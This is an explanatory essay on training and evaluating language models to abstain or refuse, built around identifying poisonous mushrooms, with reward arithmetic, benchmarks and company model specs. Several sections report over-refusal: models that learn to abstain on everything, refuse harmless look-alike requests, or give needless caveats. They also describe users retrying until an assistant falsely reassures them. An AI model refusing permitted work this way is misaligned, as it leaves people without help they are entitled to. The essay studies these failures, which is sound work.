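A more structured prompt can work better. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.5, to list the facts a question depended on and rate their confidence in each. The models answered only if their average confidence was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models abstained on about 12% of questions. Şenol classes 69% of those abstentions as lost value, or roughly two good answers lost for each mistake avoided. That trade would be well worth making when a wrong answer could kill, but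 not when mistakes do little harm.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues then changed the training itself. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a number the developer chooses. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − λ(1 − p).

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

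p > λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 means the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 10 raises this threshold to 91%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 99%. The training builds in Chow's rule for equally bad errors, which uses a single threshold.

The method worked well on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got about 15% of the puzzles wrong after ordinary training. With a penalty of 1, it got about 3% wrong and abstained on about 20%, mostly the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right.

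Mohamadi and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, for competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, and the version with no penalty could solve three-quarters of those. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and the share of right answers hardly changed.

The results for medical exam questions are the most relevant. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on one set, MedMCQA, and also tested it on another, MedQA, which has much longer questions about individual patients.

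| Penalty | Confidence needed | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: right when it answered | MedQA: answered | MedQA: right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.4% | – | 0.5% | – |

At penalties from 1 to 5, the model's answers were right more often than the threshold required, even on the unfamiliar questions. But this small model had little medical knowledge, so when its answers reached 87% reliability, it was answering only one question in 14.

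### Separate penalties for "safe" and "dangerous"

Reinforced Hesitation treats a wrong "safe" and a wrong "dangerous" as equally bad. If a developer sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 100 to prevent poisonings, the model must be 99% sure before it answers either "safe" or "dangerous", so it should answer "I don't know" about a mushroom with a 98% chance of being a death cap.

The remedy is to give the two mistakes their own penalties. Suppose a right verdict still earns 1 point and abstention earns 0, but a wrong "safe" loses 100 and a wrong "dangerous" loses 1. If p is now the probability that the mushroom is deadly, the expected rewards are

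"safe": (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

"dangerous": p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The model scores highest by answering "safe" when p is below 1/101 (about 1%), "dangerous" when p is above 1/2, and "can't tell" when p is in between.

| Chance that it is deadly | "Safe" | "Dangerous" | Abstain | Best answer | Best answer if every mistake loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495 | −0.99 | 0 | "Safe" | "Safe" |
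| 5% | −4.05 | −0.9 | 0 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 40% | −39.4 | −0.2 | 0 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 90% | −89.9 | 0.8 | 0 | "Dangerous" | Abstain |

These limits differ from the 0.3% and 70% in the earlier example because a right verdict earns a point here, and the model misses that point when it abstains as well as when it is wrong. Abstaining scores 1 point less than the right answer, a wrong "dangerous" scores 2 less and a wrong "safe" scores 101 less. A developer who wants more caution can award points for abstaining. At 0.7 points per abstention, the model should reassure only when the probability of danger is below 0.3% and warn only when it is above 85%.

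The reward can also account for what people do with the answer. If one in five people eat the mushroom after hearing "I can't tell", abstaining over a death cap should lose 20 points. The model should then abstain only when the chance of a death cap is between about 1.2% and 4.5%, and give a clear warning above that.

No published experiment appears to train a language model on poisonous mushrooms with a reward like this. The arithmetic shows which behavior the reward encourages, but a model may fail to learn that behavior.

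### Confidence inside the model

A model can learn when to abstain only if it has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports such a signal in several models. The researchers gave 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o and measured the probability it assigned to its choice. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a reminder that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

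GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence caused the abstentions by altering the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7% when they raised it. About two-thirds of the effect came from the change in confidence, and most of the rest from a change in how readily the model answered at a given level of confidence.

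Encouragingly, this suggests that training can build on a mechanism the models already have. But a model that is 77% confident that a mushroom is edible leaves a 23% chance that it isn't. GPT-4o also switched gradually from abstaining to answering, and only 69% of its answers were right. Its raw probabilities were so extreme that the researchers had to correct them with a separate set of 1,000 questions.

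Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second one to check its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. The checker learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The system showed an answer only if the checker's estimate of its chance of being right exceeded a threshold.

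On trivia questions, the checker did better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. With the checker, the system answered more questions (30.9% rather than 20.2%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (14.5% rather than 23.0%). These figures combine results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Training the answering model directly gave inconsistent results. For example, tying the reward to the requested threshold helped in two training runs and hurt in a third, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Developers who use such training should therefore test the exact model they intend to release.

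A separate checker is useful for dangerous questions because the developer can give it a strict cutoff for "safe" verdicts and a looser one for warnings, then adjust either without retraining the assistant.

### Different questions need different penalties

An assistant may get a question about a film and a question about a mushroom in the same conversation, so a single penalty for wrong answers won't suit both. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with penalties that varied from 0 to 10 and appeared in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across that range. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the rate changed by 34 points.

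*UtilityBench* tests whether existing models take the stakes into account without being given a number for them. Each of its 15,000 questions has its own penalty for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, AI judges compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking correlated fairly well with that of 25 people (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

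Half the questions have an answer. The others lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should decline or ask for clarification. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer incurs the question's penalty, and a needless refusal loses 2 points. The overall score runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The table shows five of the 20 models, all running without extended reasoning.

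| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined when it should | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could answer the most questions correctly but scored lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which could answer far fewer. Sol gained points on subjects where mistakes do little harm and lost more points on subjects where mistakes do a lot of harm. But a test in which half the questions call for a refusal favours cautious models. The ranking began to change noticeably when the researchers raised the penalty for a needless refusal from 2 points to 8.

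More reasoning didn't reliably help. Turning on MiMo V2.5's reasoning mode raised the share of answerable questions it got right from 60.5% to 73.7%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 82.1% to 57.6%. Its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

The researchers also tried two kinds of instruction on four models. Reminding the models that they could refuse raised every score by 0.07 to 0.13. Telling them to weigh the risk of each question first raised one model's score by 0.14 but two others' by almost nothing. For questions about poisons, medicines and wiring, a developer would do better to set the penalties in advance than to let the model estimate them.

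*UtilityBench* still assigns only one penalty to each question. "Can I eat this?" would have the same penalty whether the model wrongly said yes or wrongly said no, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model weighs the two mistakes properly.

### Models that stop answering

A large penalty can teach a model to abstain from everything. This happened twice in the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, for different reasons.

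The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 99% of questions. It needed to be 91% sure of an answer before giving it, and none of the versions trained with smaller penalties had been right more than 87% of the time when they answered. Given how little the model knew, abstaining on nearly every question was close to the best it could do, though a model that knew more medicine could answer more often.

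The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 also stopped answering entirely, but in its case answering would have scored better. An answer needed a 95% chance of being right to be worthwhile, and the version trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. When scored with a penalty of 20, that version averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while the model that never answered scored zero.

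The training method helps explain how a model can get stuck abstaining. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the responses that score better than the rest. If every response is "I don't know", they all score zero and there is nothing to reinforce. The version with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck this way. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but later on only about 10%.

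If a developer tracked only false reassurance, a model that never answered would have a perfect record. *UtilityBench* deducts a point or two for a needless "I can't tell", which would reduce the incentive to withhold answers.

The reason a model gives for abstaining also matters. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the puzzles, and in 59% of them the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "this is taking too long". That doesn't help a forager who needs to know that the base of the stem is missing from the photograph. Every "I don't know" earned the same reward, so training did not encourage useful explanations. Mohamadi and colleagues mention a 2026 method called Abstain-R1 that also rewards a model for correctly stating what information is missing, which would suit dangerous questions better.

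### When "I don't know" gives way

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest passing a question to a less cautious model whenever a cautious one abstains. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models raised the share of right answers from 63% to 90%. It also raised the share of wrong answers from 2.75% to almost 10%, because the last model had no penalty for mistakes and answered nearly everything. The extra mistakes may be acceptable for homework, but if the chain were used to identify mushrooms, the most doubtful photographs would go to the model most likely to guess. In that case, the chain should end with a person who can examine the specimen.

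Asking the same model again has a similar effect. The puzzle model with a penalty of 1 abstained on 19.5% of puzzles when it had one attempt. When the researchers repeated the question after each abstention, up to 64 attempts, it abstained on 0.5%. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%.

A forager might do the same thing by tapping "try again" until the assistant names an edible species. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of wrongly saying "safe" each time it sees a particular photograph of a death cap, and abstains otherwise. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 40% chance of saying "safe" at least once. The assistant should therefore keep to its first "I can't tell" until the person supplies new evidence, and developers should test what happens when someone keeps asking.

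### Too few poisons to learn from

Training with a penalty of 100 teaches a model little about death caps if few of the training questions involve them. The medical experiment used 25,600 training questions. If one mushroom in 10,000 were a death cap, a training set of that size would contain two or three. The model would earn a point for each of thousands of "safe" answers between one large penalty and the next.

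When death caps are rare, a model can score well by calling every mushroom safe, even if it has learned nothing that separates them from edible ones. If one in 200 mushrooms is deadly, always answering "safe" earns an average of 0.995 − 0.5, or about 0.5 points, under the reward with separate penalties. If one in 50 is deadly, the same policy loses about one point per mushroom, and the model should abstain every time. The reward works as intended in both cases, since a ratio of 100 to 1 makes answering "safe" worthwhile when the danger is up to about 1%. But a developer who won't accept a system that misses every death cap needs a higher penalty or a separate limit on misses.

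Adding more death caps to the training set, the obvious solution, also raises the effective penalty for missing one. Suppose one mushroom in 100 is deadly in the woods and one in two is deadly in training. Death caps are then 99 times as common in training, relative to edible mushrooms, as they are in the woods. If the penalty stays at 100, the model will learn to act as though a missed death cap were 9,900 times as bad as a false alarm. A cautious developer may want this, but should know it is happening. To keep the original ratio, the developer can divide every reward and penalty for a death cap by 99.

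Even with plenty of death caps in its training data, a model may not be able to tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk. The only model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained to more than 99% reliability was solving logic puzzles, where the question contains all the evidence and the model can check its solution against it. A model can't check a mushroom identification this way if the photograph doesn't show the base of the stem. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested a method that trains a model to state its confidence as a number. On mathematics problems, the model gave some wrong answers with high confidence, and its confidence in many right answers fell below the strictest threshold.

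Wrong labels do more damage as the penalty grows. With a penalty of 100, a single edible mushroom mislabelled as a death cap would cancel the reward for 100 correct reassurances. In the sample that researchers reviewed for *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 40 of the 150 responses were correct but had been marked wrong by the software, usually because of their wording. Given how the researchers drew the sample, these counts don't show how often the software makes such mistakes overall.

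### Penalties that don't carry over

A model may abstain at the right times on one kind of question but not on another. The medical model's caution carried over from short exam questions to long ones, but both sets were multiple-choice medical questions. The checker trained on trivia did worse on NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into Google. At a threshold of 85%, at most 15% of the answers it let through should have been wrong.

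| Questions | Share answered | Wrong when it answered | Limit implied by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 20.9% | 11.3% | 15% |
| NQ-Open | 4.3% | 33.8% | 15% |

On the new questions, the checker let through very few answers, and a third of those were wrong. Across the two thresholds, the system would have scored better by never answering. Some of the "wrong" answers were marking errors, but correcting the ones the reviewer found did not change that result. A developer who saw only how rarely the system answered might have concluded that it was careful.

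A checker trained on Danish fungi could fail in the same way in California, where different species grow. The developer would need to test it on local mushrooms and reset the cutoff, or have the app abstain in regions where the checker hasn't been tested.

### Effects on other refusals

Training a model to admit ignorance could also change how it responds to requests it ought to refuse. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests are distinct but linked inside three small models. Suppressing honest abstention also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

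That experiment didn't involve abstention training, so it can't show how large the side effect would be in practice. It does suggest that the greater risk comes from training a model to say "I don't know" less often, which developers may do when users complain about unhelpful answers. After any such change, they should retest the model on harmful requests as well as on mushrooms. They should also check for the opposite effect, because a model trained to abstain more often about mushrooms might start refusing harmless questions, such as how to change a light bulb.

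## What assistants are told to say instead of a verdict

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Both companies want their models to consider how much harm an answer could do. But neither document gives a ratio for weighing false reassurance against false alarm, or a threshold for how sure a model must be before it reassures someone like the mushroom forager. The model has to judge for itself how much worse a poisoning is than a wasted meal.

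### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from May 2024, and its latest version came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values the Spec is now based on: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and honesty includes being truthful about what it is unsure of.

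KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In OpenAI's example, a program that automatically pays invoices checks with its user before paying one with changed bank details. An assistant should take at least as much care when a photograph of a mushroom hides the base of the stem.

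OpenAI also wants the model to warn people about bad decisions without deciding for them. A model that acts on its own view of what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This approach is close to Mill's view of the man at the unsafe bridge, but it doesn't help the model decide when to say "safe".

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In the invoice example, almost anybody would ask. An example about a mushroom with a 0.2% chance of being deadly would teach a model much more about how to weigh false reassurance against false alarm. He also notes that when OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, it now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and illegality,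 which he considers a mistake.

An earlier update, on 18 August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The guidance on false premises matters when a cook sends a picture of a death cap and asks, "How long should I fry this field mushroom?" The assistant should question the identification before it gives a cooking time.

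Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, relies more openly on judgement. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic previously trained Claude on a simpler list of principles. The new document asks Claude to consider how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether those people have accepted the risk. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, and criticises needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally respect their choice.

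Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send the same message, then choose the best response across all of them. The earlier calculations for 10,000 photographs follow the same approach. The constitution mentions tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one requester in a million might use the help to hurt others. That figure applies to the misuse of correct answers and doesn't cover the harm to people who trust a wrong one.

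The constitution is firmer about emergencies. *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes its rule that Claude should "always refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when a life is at risk. A company that builds a recipe app on Claude can restrict it to recipes but can't switch off this protection. The constitution has no equally firm rule against needless referrals, such as those that overloaded the French poison centres.

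OpenAI added a comparable principle, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", in February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the order of the steps for replacing a light switch. The recommended reply starts by telling them to turn off the power at the breaker, although they hadn't asked about safety. The reply would be even better if it also told them to test the wires.

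Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit inaccurate answers that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Calling a death cap edible clearly breaks that rule, whereas calling a field mushroom poisonous usually doesn't, because the harm is too small. The rule treats the two errors differently but doesn't specify how much more weight one should get than the other.

These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even though each developer's own models did the judging. The models tested are now old, but a developer would need far better compliance for a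 rule about death caps.

### Rules about medical advice

Since October 2025, OpenAI's separate usage policies have prohibited customers from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but OpenAI replied that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

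The corresponding principle in the February 2025 Model Spec is "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Mowshowitz lists it as a developer-level rule, so a company building a medical app can change it but an ordinary user can't. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare developers, with a note that they "do not replace professional medical judgment", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

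Whether a statement is information or advice is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. "Co-trimoxazole and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level" is information, while "don't take the antibiotic until you've spoken to a pharmacist today" is advice, and a patient prescribed both drugs needs to hear both statements. "Most people take those two drugs together without trouble" is also information, but it could falsely reassure someone with weak kidneys. A model that avoids advice may leave out the instruction that would protect the patient and still mislead them about the danger.

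### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by collecting requests it should turn down, such as "How do I blow up a house?", and pairing each with a refusal. They then train the model on these pairs, mixing in ordinary questions so that it keeps answering those. In a further round of training, they can reward it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

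A model may learn to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a small model this way and then asked it how to blow up a balloon. It refused, on the grounds that it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm or damage. The words "deadly" and "poisonous" in a forager's question could also trigger a refusal.

Training on malicious requests also fits mushroom identification poorly, because it teaches a model when to withhold a correct answer, as it often should when asked about bombs. A forager should get a correct answer, and the danger is that the model will give a wrong one. If the model learns only to detect bad intentions, it may classify the forager as harmless and confidently call a death cap edible.

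OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) classed a wrong medication dose as an execution error, to be reduced by expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to make an informed decision. It reserved "refusal or extra caution" for certain harmful instructions. A wrong verdict on a mushroom is also an execution error, so the remedy is a more honest answer rather than a refusal, which would withhold the warning along with the mistake.

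### Rewarding a safe answer

By October 2025, the phrase in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had become "refusal or safe completion". Safe completion is a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Instead of deciding whether a request deserves an answer, the method scores the answer itself, for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

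reward = h × s.

A detailed but dangerous answer scores zero because its safety score is zero, and a bare refusal scores low because it is safe but not very helpful. The model scores highest by giving as much help as it safely can, which may mean explaining the general principle, suggesting a safer alternative or saying why it is withholding a detail. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework composition. The older model o3 gave the technical details, while GPT-5 withheld them and offered to help do the job safely and legally.

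Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completion, with o3, which it had trained to refuse. They also compared the two training methods in a controlled experiment. Safe completion made the models more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Their unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. These tests were about people who might misuse information, so they don't show that the method prevents false reassurance.

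The reward could even encourage false reassurance if a developer applied it carelessly to mushrooms. Suppose asking for a picture of the stem base is completely safe and scores 0.7 for helpfulness, while "It's edible" scores 1 if the mushroom is edible and 0 if it is a death cap. The expected reward for "It's edible" is 1 minus the chance of a death cap, which is more than 0.7 whenever that chance is below 30%. The reward can't go below zero, so a missed death cap scores only slightly worse than an unhelpful answer.

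The developer could subtract points for a deadly error, as in the earlier training examples with separate penalties. Or the grader could judge whether the photograph justified the answer. "It's edible" would then score zero for any picture that showed only the cap, even if the mushroom was an edible field mushroom, and the model would learn to ask for a picture of the base of the stem.

### Needless and missed refusals

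Whichever method a developer uses, the model may decline questions it should answer or answer questions it should decline. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors. It tests whether models abstain when the supplied documents are too contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete to support an answer, but it doesn't test physical danger.

Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the test could answer from a single document. They altered the questions or documents in 176 ways to make 1,600 test cases. Slight alterations left a question answerable, but after larger ones the model was supposed to decline and give the right reason.

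The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly declined 73.0% of the unanswerable questions. On a second set, in which each question came with several documents, it scored only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Someone who shows an assistant a photograph, a page from a field guide and a friend's description is also giving it several sources that may conflict.

GPT-4o, another of the 2024–25 models in the test, was extremely cautious on the single-document questions. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. If half of all questions were unanswerable, roughly one in ten of its answers would be to a question it should have declined. It gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time.

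Larger models and longer reasoning didn't improve the scores, but Muhamed and colleagues concluded that developers can train the skill. In a September 2026 paper, Kim and Kim found one way to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They split each refusal in a training set into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of the danger, and trained separate copies of four small models on different parts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

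| Training replies | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless questions the model answered, though the model also answered slightly more harmful requests on one of the two tests. Just moving the phrase from the start of the reply to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%. A model that begins every refusal with the same words may learn to produce them whenever a question looks alarming, before addressing what the person asked.

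These harmless questions only sounded dangerous. "Can I eat this?" sounds harmless, but a wrong answer may be deadly, so a model could score very well on both columns of harmful requests and yet give an answer that poisons someone. Explanations that name the danger would still be useful training for mushroom questions, because the forager needs to read them.

### Five replies to one photograph

Suppose again that someone sends a photograph of a pale mushroom cap and asks "Can I eat this?" without saying whether they have already eaten any. The assistant could reply in several ways.

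| Reply | What can go wrong before the meal | What can go wrong after the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "That's a field mushroom, so yes" | False reassurance, and the person eats a death cap | The person stays at home while the toxin reaches the liver |
| Hedged verdict: "Probably a field mushroom, but be careful" | The person eats it because of "probably", or throws away a good mushroom because of "be careful" | The person decides to wait for symptoms |
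| Refusal: "I can't help with wild mushrooms" | The person guesses or asks a less careful app | The person loses time looking for help elsewhere |
| Request for evidence: "Can you show me the base of the stem?" | The person follows a wrong verdict after the second picture, or gives up on a good mushroom | The person goes back to the woods instead of ringing for help |
| Referral: "Ring the poison centre now and keep any leftovers" | A needless call | A needless call if the mushroom was edible |

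A wrong verdict of "poisonous" usually wastes an edible mushroom if it comes before the meal, and may cause a frightening trip to hospital if it comes afterwards. Asking for evidence is the best of the five responses before the meal if a picture of the stem could change the advice, but it can be one of the most harmful afterwards, when every hour matters. A referral is more useful after the meal than before it.

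The assistant doesn't know which situation it is in, so it should cover both in its first message:

"I can't tell from this picture, so don't eat it. If anyone already has, ring a poison centre now, even if they feel well, and keep what's left of the mushroom. If nobody has, I can tell you which parts to photograph, though I can't confirm that it's safe to eat."

The assistant can ask "Have you eaten any of it?", but it should give the emergency advice first, because waiting for a reply would take longer and the person might put the phone down before answering. It should also warn against inducing vomiting unless the poison centre recommends it, since people often try this at home, as the mother in Wuhan did with her son. If someone has collapsed, is having a seizure or can't breathe properly, the user should call an ambulance instead of the poison centre.

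The words "if anyone already has" also spare the poison centre unnecessary calls. Suppose 10,000 people send such photographs and 200 of them have eaten the mushroom. If the assistant told everyone to ring and they all did, the centre would receive 10,000 calls, which would take 250 hours at 40 an hour, the rate Marseille receives on busy evenings. If it told only those who had eaten the mushroom to ring, the centre would receive 200 calls, all from people who might need treatment.

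### A fixed rule or judgement

A developer could leave these decisions to the model's judgement or impose a fixed rule such as "never confirm edibility from a photograph". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) reserved rules for high-stakes situations with unacceptable consequences, but added that they "simply aren't the right tool" for many other conflicts. OpenAI and Anthropic still combine rules with judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes firm safety boundaries from defaults that others can change. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with bioweapons.

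For mushrooms, the expected losses strongly favour a rule. In every 10,000 photographs, the imaginary app from the earlier calculation called 7,920 edible mushrooms and 17 death caps edible. If everyone followed its advice, the good meals would be worth about $158,000 at $20 each, and the poisonings would be as bad as losing $24 million. The app's reassurance would be worthwhile only if it missed no more than about one death cap in 900.

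The balance also depends on how common death caps are. With the same app, the rule would waste more than it saved if fewer than about one mushroom in 15,000 were a death cap. That may be true in some places, but an assistant rarely has good evidence that it is dealing with one of them. In the Swiss inspections, 1.7% of harvests contained a lethal species.

A fixed rule is also easier to test. A developer can check that an assistant never calls a mushroom edible by showing it any photographs of wild mushrooms and having software search the replies, whereas checking whether "edible" verdicts are correct requires photographs of mushrooms that experts have identified. A rule also gives the model grounds to keep withholding a verdict when a user taps "try again" or insists that their grandmother always ate these mushrooms.

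One argument for judgement is that the rule fails in some cases. A model can follow it and still answer "This looks like a field mushroom", which many people would take as a yes. It can also decline to confirm edibility but forget to ask whether a child has swallowed a piece. Applied too literally, the rule would stop an assistant from saying that sealed supermarket mushrooms in a user's photograph are fit to eat. Each problem could have its own exception, but a long list of exceptions would be harder to test and would still miss some cases.

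Anthropic also objects that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when that wouldn't help them. A model trained to follow this rule might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and behave accordingly elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but the experiments in which changing one kind of abstention altered others make it plausible. Giving the model the reason along with the rule might reduce the risk.

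The best policy for mushrooms is probably a narrow rule that leaves other decisions to the assistant's judgement. The assistant should never tell someone from a photograph that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, or name an edible species without warning that the name may be wrong. It can decide which features to explain, what evidence to request and how urgently to send someone for help. If assistants eventually miss fewer than one death cap in 900 on new photographs, developers should reconsider the rule.

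The same rule would be harmful for medicines, because it could frighten patients into stopping a drug they need. A better fixed rule is to look up the pair of drugs in an interaction database before answering, then use judgement about the patient and how to word the answer. For household wiring, a useful rule would be never to tell someone a wire is dead without also telling them to test it.
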